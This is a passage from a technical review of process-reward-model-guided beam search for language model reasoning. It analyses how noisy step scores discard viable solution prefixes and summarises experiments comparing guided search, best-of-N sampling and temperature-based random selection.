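Suppose one of eight candidates is viable and has an advantage of one noise unit over the other seven. Suppose also that the cutoff equals the viable candidate's noise-free score, so $a=0$. The viable prefix falls below the cutoff half the time. Each wrong prefix clears it with probability 16%, and at least one of the seven does so with probability 70%. The search therefore loses the viable prefix with probability at least 35%. With sixteen candidates, only one of them viable, the same cutoff gives a lower bound of 46%.

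The true losses are considerably higher, because the viable prefix can also score above the cutoff and still lose to a wrong prefix that scores even higher. With a single viable prefix, the exact probability of keeping it is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z+\gamma)^{N^-}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density. This comes to 39% for eight candidates and 26% for sixteen, so the search loses the viable prefix 61% and 74% of the time. The highest of seven noise draws is on average 1.35 noise units above zero, and the highest of fifteen is 1.74 above, which is more than the viable prefix's advantage in both cases.

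The correlations from Cinquin and colleagues imply an advantage of roughly one noise unit. However, they pooled scores from many problems, while a search compares candidates for a single problem.

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound in the other direction. A search discards the best of $N$ candidates with probability at most $(N-1)\exp(-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected score and any other's. For eight candidates and a gap of one noise unit ($\Delta = \sigma$), the bound is 5.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. It falls below 5% only when the gap is about 4.5 noise units. The "best" candidate here is the one the PRM itself would score highest once the step was complete, and it may not be correct.

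Dalal, Hallak and colleagues analyse a pool with one correct candidate in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. They approximate the luck of the best wrong score as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ for $n$ candidates, and predict that search stops helping when this exceeds the correct candidate's advantage $\Delta$. The largest useful pool is then

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

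which is only 2.6 candidates for an advantage of one noise unit. A pool of sixteen needs an advantage of 2.33.

However, in their model, search always picks the correct candidate more often than a random draw would, even when the pool exceeds this limit, because all candidates have equally noisy scores and the correct one has the highest average. With eight candidates, search picks it 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random draw. When they guided the search by perplexity, accuracy with four prefixes fell below that of unguided sampling, by 5.4 points for the Llama model and 3.9 for the Mistral model, but both drops are less than two standard errors. If the drops are real, something other than equal, independent noise must cause them, such as a consistent preference for fluent wrong steps.

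### Rare prefixes and undervalued prefixes

The claim about unusual solutions adds bias to the noise. Suppose that the PRM undervalues the viable prefix by one noise unit because its method is unfamiliar. This removes the prefix's advantage, so all eight candidates have the same chance of winning. The best bound for eight candidates rises to about 0.65, and the exact probability of losing the viable prefix is 87.5%. The bias cuts the prefix's chance of survival to about a third of what it was, but noise alone already eliminated it 61% of the time.

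Noise can also make a search appear to favour familiar methods. Suppose that four of the eight candidates are viable, three using the standard method and one an unusual method, all with the same advantage of one noise unit. The search keeps a viable prefix 85% of the time. Each of the four is equally likely to be kept, so the standard method survives 63% of the time and the unusual one 21%. This difference arises because more candidates use the standard method, not because the PRM scores it higher. A count of surviving methods would therefore show a difference even without bias, so an experiment to show that a PRM is biased would have to compare individual candidates of equal quality.

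### More candidates

The sixteen-candidate example assumed that all eight extra candidates were wrong. Theorem 2 in Joo and Klabjan's paper instead supposes that the generator writes $N$ candidates independently, each viable with probability $p$. The probability of a loss is then at least

$$(1-p)^N+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}\,\Phi(a)^k\Big[1-\Phi(a+\gamma)^{N-k}\Big]$$

The term $(1-p)^N$ is the probability that the generator proposes no viable step. The sum averages the bound from Theorem 1 over the possible numbers of viable candidates. A larger $N$ makes the generator more likely to propose a viable step, but it also adds wrong prefixes that might be selected by chance. Joo and Klabjan conclude that adding candidates alone may not solve the problem.

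But in their own model, adding candidates makes the search more likely to end the step with a viable prefix, however rarely the generator writes a viable step. Suppose $p$ is 1/8 and the advantage is one noise unit. Going from eight candidates to sixteen cuts the probability of having no viable candidate from 34% to 12%, and raises the probability of ending the step with a viable prefix from 32% to 40%. With 64 candidates, the latter reaches 55%. Adding candidates did harm in the sixteen-candidate example only because all the extra ones were assumed to be wrong.

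Experiments have not shown the expected gain. When Cinquin and colleagues kept one prefix and raised the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20, average accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%. Possible reasons are that the extra candidates were much like the first six and that the PRM's errors were not independent.

### A wider beam

If the search keeps $w$ prefixes, one lucky wrong candidate is no longer enough to push out the viable one. At least $w$ of them have to outscore it at the same step. In the bound, the chance that at least one wrong prefix clears the cutoff becomes the chance that at least $w$ do:

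$$P(\text{no viable prefix kept})\;\ge\;\Phi(a)^{N^\star}\,P\big(\text{Binomial}(N^-,\,1-\Phi(a+\gamma))\ge w\big)$$

The table gives the best bound and the exact loss for pools with one viable prefix.

| Candidates | Advantage of the viable prefix (noise units) | Prefixes kept | Best bound | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
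| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Keeping four of eight candidates helps a great deal, but it means discarding only half of them. In practice, the pool usually grows with the beam. Joo and Klabjan's searches extend every prefix four times, so they always keep a quarter of the candidates. If a rare viable prefix still appears only once in the pool, the search has a 41% chance of discarding it when keeping two of eight, and still about a 37% chance when keeping a quarter of a very large pool. If the PRM also undervalues that prefix by one noise unit, the chance is 75% at any pool size. Widening the beam this way protects a rare solution mainly by giving the generator more chances to write it again.

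### Ten steps in a row

A search has to keep a viable prefix at every step. If $\delta_t$ is the minimum probability of a loss at step $t$, given that the search has survived so far, the paper's Corollary 3 limits the probability of surviving $T$ steps to at most

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\delta_t)$$

The paper's version averages this product over possible search histories. If the chance of loss is at least 0.35 at each of ten steps, the chance of survival is at most $0.65^{10}$, or about 1%. With the exact loss of 61% per step, the chance of survival is about one in 14,000.

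Even so, independent sampling would do far worse. If only one in eight candidate steps is viable at each of ten steps, an unguided generator produces a viable complete solution about once in a billion attempts. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make this the main argument for searching step by step in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with solution length for best-of-N, but grows only polynomially for their version of beam search.

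But their guarantee does not cover rare solutions, because the proof requires the correct path to be more probable than any alternative of the same length at every step. Their search ranks prefixes by the generator's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. They construct a case that violates the proof's condition, in which a search that keeps one prefix loses the correct path at least 75% of the time. This holds however many samples the search draws, because more samples only give a more accurate estimate of a score that favours the wrong path.

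Assuming that all ten steps are equally difficult is also pessimistic. Suppose a solution needs one unusual step, at which one candidate out of eight is viable, followed by nine routine steps, at which seven of the eight are viable. The search fails at each routine step only about 2% of the time, and it survives all ten steps with probability 32%. A solution with one unusual step is therefore much more likely to survive than one in which every step is unusual.

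*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) gives a simpler version of the same calculation. If a verifier wrongly rejects a viable node with probability $\alpha$ at each check, a correct path with $M$ checks survives with probability $(1-\alpha)^M$. With a 5% error rate and ten checks, that probability is about 60%. The chance of solving the problem is at least this high, because a solver that loses one correct path may still finish by another.

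### Gaussian, equal and independent errors

The size of these losses depends on the Gaussian assumption, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, such errors are more common, and the highest score in a large pool may be almost entirely due to one of them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value is not, the benefit of selection eventually disappears.

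The simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026) show the same contrast in best-of-N. With Gaussian errors, adding candidates, up to the maximum of 512 tested, never lowered true quality. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, quality first rose and then fell. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) proves that an intermediate outcome is also possible. When true quality is Gaussian and the noise is Gumbel, which has a somewhat heavier upper tail than a Gaussian, the gain from best-of-N levels off at a fixed limit.

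Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two reward models for general text. The scores looked light-tailed in two of three samples and ambiguous in the third. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but these models were not PRMs, and the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of true value.

The assumption of equal noise is more doubtful, since PRM scores seem to be noisier on unfamiliar text. In the earlier example, one prefix in eight is viable and has an advantage of one original noise unit. If the noise doubles for only the seven wrong prefixes, the viable one survives 14% of the time instead of 39%, which is hardly better than a random draw. If the noise doubles for only the viable prefix, its survival rate rises to 43%, because it often needs a lucky high score to beat the other seven, and more noise makes such scores more likely. Noise that increases with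 unfamiliarity can therefore help an unusual correct prefix, as long as its competitors are familiar. *Whether or Where?* reports simulations in which errors whose size varied between candidates could make best-of-N perform worse than random selection.

Joo and Klabjan say that errors may be correlated across similar prefixes. Suppose all seven wrong prefixes contain the same mistake and the PRM's scores for them are off by the same amount. They then act as a single competitor, and a search that keeps one prefix loses the viable one 24% of the time instead of 61%. But a wider beam no longer helps, because if one of the seven outscores the viable prefix, they all do. A beam of four still loses the viable prefix 24% of the time, compared with 18% when errors are independent. For this reason, Joo and Klabjan propose penalising a beam for holding similar prefixes.

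### Noise that shrinks with depth

Joo and Klabjan also assume that neither the noise nor the limit on the bias increases from one step to the next, so the probability of a spuriously high score should not rise as a solution gets longer, other things being equal. The probability that a loss has already occurred still grows with each step. Their bounds do not need the noise to shrink, since each step has its own $\sigma_t$, but the assumption affects which solutions are most at risk, because different methods often separate in their opening steps, when the scores would be noisiest.

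Two studies suggest that early scores are less reliable, as the model assumes. Cinquin and colleagues found that scores were less reliable the further they were from the end of the solution, although they describe this as reliability degrading with reasoning depth, which sounds like the opposite. *ReARTeR* (2025), a study of reasoning with retrieved documents, also reports that PRMs predict rewards less accurately at early steps.

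Joo and Klabjan also cite *PRM-BAS* (2025), in which Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM for models that reason about images and text. They found that rollout success rates varied more between early steps than between late ones, and that the PRM's training loss was higher early on, so they start with a wide beam and narrow it as the solution develops. Neither finding measures PRM noise directly. More variable success rates might mean larger real differences between candidates, which would make selection easier. The minimum cross-entropy loss also depends on the label. Even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.69 for a soft label of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for a label of 0.9, so the loss would be higher wherever outcomes were less certain.

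### No way back after a cut

Beam search cannot recover a prefix that it has deleted, but it may still reach the correct answer from the prefixes it kept. In practice, a prefix is "non-viable" if the generator is unlikely to recover from it. Recovery is almost always possible, because a solver can notice the mistake and start again. The better a generator is at correcting itself, the less a bad selection lowers its chance of reaching the correct answer.

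Joo and Klabjan tested the effect of noise by adding Gaussian noise to the scores of a Skywork PRM as it guided a Qwen generator through 100 problems from MATH-500. A standard deviation of 0.1 slightly improved the accuracy of ordinary beam search, from 71% to 73%. A standard deviation of 1 lowered it by 12.7% of its original value, and a standard deviation of 3 by 16.9%. (The paper also gives the noise-free accuracy as 76%, but only 71% turns these percentages into whole numbers of problems, 62 and 59.)

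If the PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do, noise with a standard deviation of 3 makes the selection nearly random. The search still solved 59 of the 100 problems, so viable prefixes must have been common on most of those 59, unlike in the one-in-eight example. On such problems, a search could discard an unusual correct method at the first step and still reach the right answer by an ordinary one, so its accuracy would not show the loss.

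## Experiments on whether guided search loses correct solutions

Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct, can reveal losses that accuracy does not. If a guided search produces 32 wrong solutions to a problem and 32 independent attempts include a right one, the guidance probably did harm. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) makes this comparison for sets of up to 32 solutions.

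### A lead that disappears with more samples

They fine-tuned two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, each on the training problems of GSM8K or MATH. For each generator they trained a PRM on the Math-Shepherd data, and also a value model, which predicts eventual success. Beam search kept $b$ prefixes, extended each eight times per step and ended with $b$ complete solutions. They compared it with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes $b$ independent solutions.

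On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 points with one solution per problem. Repeated sampling improved faster with more solutions, had moved ahead by the time there were 16 per problem, and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, PRM-guided search trailed repeated sampling by close to 30 points at 32 solutions. Search guided by the value model did better than PRM-guided search on MATH, but repeated sampling still overtook it at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

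The table breaks down the MATH results for DeepSeekMath by difficulty, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. Each figure is the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points.

| Test problems | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
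| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +8.1 | −46.1 | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +5.0 | −39.1 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

At 32 solutions, guided search generally falls further behind on harder problems, which are the ones where guidance ought to be most useful.

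The last two rows test problems from a difficulty level that the researchers had removed from the training data. For the value model, removing the level widened the deficit at 32 solutions by 6.5 points on level 4 and 8.9 on level 5. For the PRM, the deficit widened by only 2.3 and 1.3 points, or about three and two problems. The generator wasn't trained on the missing level either, so even these changes may not be due to the scores. The PRM lost many correct solutions in this experiment, but it lost almost as many on familiar difficulty levels as on unfamiliar ones.

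The PRM may also have been poor. Yu and colleagues found noise and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data, and suspect that these flaws are why the PRM did worse than the value model.

### Where the searches failed

To find out why coverage was low, the researchers traced the failed searches. They traced only searches that used the value model and kept 8 of 64 candidates, but they expected PRM-guided search to behave similarly. At each step they had the generator finish every candidate several times, 4 times on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. A candidate counted as viable if any of these completions reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to the generator if some step had no viable candidate, and to selection if there were viable candidates but the search kept none of them. Selection accounted for between 77.1% and 88.6% of the failures, depending on the generator and the problems.

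These percentages probably overstate the share of failures caused by the value model. On MATH, the test uses $64 \times 16 = 1{,}024$ completions at every step, and a candidate counts as viable if even one of its completions succeeds by chance. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally poor and each completion has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the right answer. About 64% of such steps would still contain a "viable" candidate. A search that kept eight candidates at random would be recorded as making a selection failure about 52% of the time, even though no candidate was better than the others.

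The failures were concentrated at steps where few of the candidates were viable. Of all the results in these experiments, this comes closest to measuring whether search loses unusual solutions, but it concerns solutions that the generator rarely produces, not ones that are unfamiliar to the scorer. Random selection would produce the same pattern. A search that keeps 8 of 64 candidates at random loses a single viable candidate 87.5% of the time, but if 16 are viable, it loses all of them only 9% of the time.

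Generating more candidates did not prevent the loss of correct solutions. As the researchers generated more opening steps per problem, up to 256, the share of problems with at least one viable opening rose, but the share for which the PRM or value model kept a viable one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Independent Gaussian errors, as in Joo and Klabjan's model, would not explain a fall.

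### Equal samples and equal compute

In these comparisons, a search that returns 32 solutions has the generator write 256 candidates at every step, while repeated sampling writes 32. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, give a formula for the full cost. For a beam search that keeps $B_1$ prefixes and extends each $B_2$ times over $L$ steps, it comes to

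$$C = 2\,B_1 B_2 L\,(T P_g + \alpha P_v)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in a step, $P_g$ and $P_v$ are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the PRM, and $\alpha$ depends on how the PRM reads a step. Writing $N$ independent solutions costs $2NLTP_g$. If $B_2 = 8$ and scoring a step costs as much as writing it, each solution from the search costs as much as sixteen independent ones. Equal sample counts therefore favour the search, and repeated sampling would have caught up sooner at equal compute.

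Coverage favours repeated sampling because it ignores how many of the returned answers are right. Suppose one method returns 32 right answers and another returns one right answer and 31 different wrong ones. Both count as a success, although a user of the second method would have to find the right answer among the 32. Yu and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter when a program can check the answers, as in formal proof or code with tests. In other cases, the accuracy of a single final answer matters more.

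### Accuracy on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues also compared the accuracy of several search methods on their 23 problem sets. The p-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests for a consistent difference from best-of-8 across the sets.

| Method | Average accuracy | p-value | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | – | 82 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes | 71.9% | 0.189 | 210 |
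| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 | 82 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.987 | 894 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not differ significantly from best-of-8 in accuracy, but beam search generated about 2.6 times as many tokens and Monte Carlo tree search about 11 times as many. All three methods were well below the eight samples' coverage of 79.8%. The paper's own method, which decides when to stop sampling steps, was no better.

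The average for Monte Carlo tree search depends heavily on one set, MMLU_STEM, which contains multiple-choice science questions. Tree search scored 31.7% on it, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. The tree search score is so close to guessing that it may reflect a technical fault. Over the other 22 sets, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%.

Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix in the tree, did much worse, with 46.0% accuracy. It reached a finished solution only 53% of the time. It compares the scores of prefixes of different lengths directly, so it can keep returning to short ones instead of completing a solution.

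Guidance can lead a generator to correct solutions as well as away from them. On the hardest problems, search sometimes found answers that independent sampling missed. Beam search solved 9 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tree search solved 8, while the eight independent samples included a correct answer for only 7. On the 2025 competition, tree search solved 7 problems and the samples included a correct answer for 6. These differences are tiny, and a second version of beam search solved only 5 of the 2024 problems.

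### Pruning half-finished text in a diffusion model

Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, measured coverage at equal compute, but with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so its partial solution is a prefix of the full text. A diffusion language model starts with a full-length text in which every position is blank and fills in positions over many rounds. Its partial solution is therefore a set of scattered words, which may include part of the last line while much of the first is still missing.

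The researchers used Dream-7B, a diffusion model that takes 128 rounds to finish a text. The guided search started eight texts, ran them for 64 rounds and kept only the one the PRM scored highest. It then made eight copies of this half-finished text, completed each separately and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers compared this with writing eight texts independently and choosing among them with an outcome reward model, which scores only finished solutions. The two methods used almost the same amount of computation, with 1,040 passes through a model of this size for guided search and 1,032 for the alternative.

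On the GSM8K problems, the eight guided texts contained an average of 1.75 distinct answers, compared with 4.31 for the eight independent ones. Coverage was 67.30% for the guided texts and 81.05% for the independent ones. The outcome reward model's choices from the independent texts were right 75.13% of the time, so even perfect choices from the guided texts would have been less accurate.

The fall in coverage is better evidence of harm than the fall in the number of distinct answers, because a good search should discard wrong answers. Each problem has only one right answer, so on average at least three of the 4.31 distinct answers were wrong.

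Zhan and colleagues also used stored runs to calculate how often a cut would remove every text that was going to end in a right answer. Keeping only the highest-scoring text would remove them all 46% of the time at the earliest stored stage, 37% at the middle and 20% at the end. Keeping four texts reduced the risk to 10% at the middle and 6% at the end. The PRM was least informative early on. Given one text that would end in a right answer and one that would not, it scored the right one higher 54% of the time when nearly everything was blank and 77% of the time when the text was almost finished.

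The clearest comparison comes from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. When the PRM was used only to rank finished programs, the top-ranked one was correct 65.47% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50.88% when the PRM was also used to prune unfinished programs, even though it was good at ranking finished ones. On GSM8K, replacing strict pruning with random resampling weighted by the same scores brought coverage back up to 77.89% and the number of distinct answers to 3.95.

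When the PRM chose among eight independent texts for each GSM8K problem, it picked a correct one 42.84% of the time, no better than a random pick. Guided search with the same PRM reached 65.18%, out of a possible 67.30%. At least one of the search's two cuts must have worked far better than the PRM's choices among independent texts. The reason is unclear, and the paper doesn't give one.

The losses may also be smaller in an ordinary beam search. A half-finished diffusion text can already contain a tentative answer, so copying it eight times may fix the answer as well as the approach, whereas the first steps of a beam-search prefix usually leave the answer undecided. The diffusion search also kept one candidate in eight, while beam searches often keep several.

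### Less varied solutions, similar coverage

Guided search can make an ordinary language model's solutions much less varied with hardly any loss of coverage. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines diversity as 1 minus the average overlap in wording between a method's solutions to the same problem. On 100 MATH problems, independent solutions had a diversity of 0.487. Beam search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reduced this to 0.147, but coverage fell only from 80 problems to 78. Beam search guided by predictions of eventual success had a diversity of 0.140 and covered 82 problems.

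Instead of strictly ranking steps, the researchers' own method accepts each proposed step with a probability that rises with two scores, one for the step's correctness and one for the chance of eventual success. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favoring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions separately this way and takes a majority vote. On the same 100 problems, one version had a diversity of 0.284 and covered 85 problems.

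The table gives accuracy on five full test sets. The generator was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compute is measured in trillions of operations per problem.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights & Knaves | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 44.6 |
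| Vote of 25, weighted by PRM scores | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 253.1 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 338.9 |
| Beam search on predicted success | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 211.4 |
| Random acceptance, five solutions | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 290.2 |

Beam search guided by step correctness beat a single sample on the two mathematics sets but lost to it on science, common sense and logic. The PRM's training on mathematics can't fully explain these losses, because the model that predicted eventual success was also trained on mathematics, and beam search with that model beat a single sample on all five sets by at least 8 points. Whether the score measured step correctness or eventual success also made a large difference.

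Beam search guided by predicted success did about as well as a weighted vote over independent solutions, using a similar amount of compute. Cinquin and colleagues found that beam search and best-of-8 were about equally accurate, but beam search used more compute.

Methods that generate similar numbers of tokens can use very different amounts of compute. Beam search on step correctness generated only a third more tokens than the plain majority vote of 25 but used 7.6 times as much compute, because a PRM several times larger than the generator had to score every candidate.

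### Results that favour search

Several studies find that guided search helps, especially when the budget is small or the generator is weak. In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N at budgets of 4 to 256 generations, after sorting the problems by how hard the generator found them. Beam search was consistently better on problems of medium difficulty. They argue that guidance helps more on these problems because the generator rarely solves them unaided. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they could roughly match best-of-N with up to four times less compute at small budgets. Similarly, the first column of the table from Yu and colleagues shows that the PRM's lead with one solution was largest at the middle difficulties, levels 2 to 4.

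*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3B Qwen model with PRM-guided search was about as accurate as a 32B model on three mathematics sets. That is a large gain over a single answer from the small model, but the comparison doesn't show whether independent sampling would have done as well with the same compute.

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) provides the strongest support for tree search. As the number of generations per problem grew, Monte Carlo tree search was the most accurate method, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When the team limited running time instead, best-of-N was ahead at first and tree search overtook it later. These results conflict with the 23-set comparison, where tree search gained nothing from eleven times as many tokens. The two teams used different PRMs,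 and the quality of the scores that tree search averages limits how well it can perform. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends tree search only with a reward model that is at least 90% accurate, beam search for hard questions on a small budget, and best-of-N for simple tasks with many samples.

Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest a compromise between beam search and best-of-N, in which each surviving prefix runs for several steps before the PRM scores new candidates. With a 7B Qwen generator on MATH-500, scoring every third step gave about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the compute that ordinary beam search needed to reach 87.5%. Scoring every step was best on small compute budgets, and on any budget for a weaker Llama generator on the MATH problems. This fits the earlier arithmetic of repeated cuts, because a search that selects less often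 has fewer chances to discard a viable prefix, and a strong generator makes fewer mistakes between selections.

### Which solutions are lost

None of these experiments sorted the lost solutions by method. Yu and colleagues measured how rare viable candidates were, Zhan and colleagues counted distinct answers, and Fadeeva and colleagues compared wording. Answers and wording don't reliably identify methods, because two solutions can reach the same answer by different methods or use the same method in different words.

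Chen, Wang and colleagues examined whether a PRM prefers certain patterns of reasoning. They recorded which of a language model's internal parameters were most active on each solution and used this to measure how similar two sets of solutions were. The similarity between solutions to mathematics tasks and solutions to coding tasks rose from 26.75 before selection to 30.95 after PRMs had chosen among them, so the chosen solutions were more alike even across subjects. But correct solutions may resemble each other more than wrong ones do, in which case any good scorer would have the same effect. In the researchers' example, solutions in which the solver reconsidered earlier work scored higher, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found with three other PRMs.

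An example from Fadeeva and colleagues better fits the suspicion about familiar paths. The problem defines a sequence by $x_1 = a$ and $x_{n+1} = 2x_n + 1$, and asks for the largest $k$ such that the first $k$ of the numbers $2^{x_1}-1$, $2^{x_2}-1$ and so on can all be prime. The answer is 2, and the proof needs an argument about divisibility. Beam search guided by step correctness instead wrote out term after term, up to $x_{21} = 1048576a + 1048575$. Every term was right, and the PRM scored nearly every step 1.000.

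A successful proof from the random-acceptance method had step scores of 0.903, 0.944, 0.939 and 0.989. This beam search ranks prefixes by the product of their step scores, which is 0.79 for the proof and almost exactly 1 for four steps of routine calculation. If both had been in the same pool, the search would have discarded the proof, even though the PRM gave all four of its steps high scores. Ranking by this product favors steps that are certain to be correct, whether or not they help solve the problem. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often the problem occurs.

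### Stronger generators

Most of these experiments used open generators with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. Bad selection should hurt a stronger generator less, but guided search also has less room to improve it. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, the weakest of three generators gained the most from PRM-guided search and the strongest gained the least.

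Chen, Wang and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained for long reasoning, on programming tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a single answer was right 36.1% of the time, a majority vote 40.1% and the PRM's choice 41.9%. On BigCodeBench, the PRM's choice was no better than a single answer. PRM scores were therefore of some use with a stronger model, but the experiments tested choosing among solutions, not pruning prefixes.

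*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested beam search on larger reasoning models. Accuracy dropped sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam was wider than two, and it levelled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. These results would apply to PRMs only if a PRM had ranked the beams, because *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* found that beam search gave very different results when guided by perplexity than when guided by PRM scores.

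Compute is a further obstacle with such models. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) notes that strong models often reason at unnecessary length even on simple questions, which increases the compute needed for every branch of a search.

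## Temperature and random resampling

Adding randomness to either generation or selection can reduce the losses from strict selection. A higher sampling temperature makes the generator's proposals more varied, and a higher selection temperature makes the search follow the PRM's scores less strictly.

### Two temperatures

A generator gives every possible next token $i$ a number $\ell_i$, called a logit, and picks token $i$ with probability

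$$P(\text{propose } i)=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/T_{\text{sample}})}{\sum_k \exp(\ell_k/T_{\text{sample}})}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at a sampling temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, these become 70%, 22% and 7%. At 0.5, the rarest token's probability falls to about 0.01%.

The selection temperature enters a formula of the same shape (a softmax), with the PRM's scores $s_j$ in place of the logits:

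$$P(\text{keep } j)=\frac{\exp(s_j/T_{\text{select}})}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/T_{\text{select}})}$$

Near zero, this always picks the highest scorer, as strict selection does. At very high temperatures every candidate has the same chance.

Raising the sampling temperature alone may achieve little. Suppose the 1% token begins the only unusual step that works, and the generator proposes eight steps. Doubling the temperature raises the chance that at least one of them begins with that token from 8% to 46%. But if the PRM scores the unusual step 0.74 and two routine wrong steps 0.84 and 0.79, as in the counting example, a search that keeps two prefixes still discards the unusual step. Proposing the same step five times doesn't help, because the PRM gives the same text the same score. A higher temperature also produces more varied mistakes, and some of these will score well by chance.

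Best-of-N discards nothing until the solutions are finished, so varied proposals are more useful there than in a guided search. *CarBoN* (2025) reports that low temperatures worked better with few samples, while large sample sizes needed higher temperatures because many samples at a low temperature are nearly identical. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the generator solves different problems at different temperatures, and that some hard questions remain unsolved at one temperature no matter how many samples it writes. Using several temperatures added 7.3 points on average across four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. A guided search would reach these extra solutions only if their early steps survived selection.

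### Keeping candidates at random

Yu and colleagues, who attributed most failed searches to selection, tried replacing strict ranking with random draws from the softmax. They used their value model, not the PRM, and again kept 8 of 64 candidates. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often at least one viable candidate survived with random draws than with strict ranking.

| Test problems | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
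|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.6 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| MATH | +2.8 | +5.4 | +6.1 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +8.7 | +11.8 | +11.2 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +5.3 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

The value model estimates a probability, so its scores should lie between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0.1, a candidate with a score of 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as a candidate with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1 it is 2.7 times as likely, and at 10 only 1.1 times. Selection at a temperature of 10 therefore almost ignored the scores, yet it beat strict ranking on all four sets of problems.

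The scores could still have been useful, because the measure counts a selection as a success if even one of the eight survivors is viable. In the earlier example with 16 viable candidates among the 64, a random eight succeeded 91% of the time, although on average only two of the eight were viable. A ranking that picks eight viable candidates at 80% of steps and eight non-viable ones at the rest would select far more viable candidates but succeed only 80% of the time. Strict ranking could behave like this if similar candidates get similar scores, since the top eight may then all contain the same mistake.

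Yu and colleagues measured single selections and did not run complete searches with random selection. A complete search at a temperature of 10 would probably be wasteful, because it would generate eight candidates for every one it kept, yet each finished solution would be about as likely to be right as an ordinary sample from the generator. Moderate randomness looks better, since score-weighted resampling restored most of the lost coverage in Zhan and colleagues' diffusion experiment.

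### Sharing out the budget

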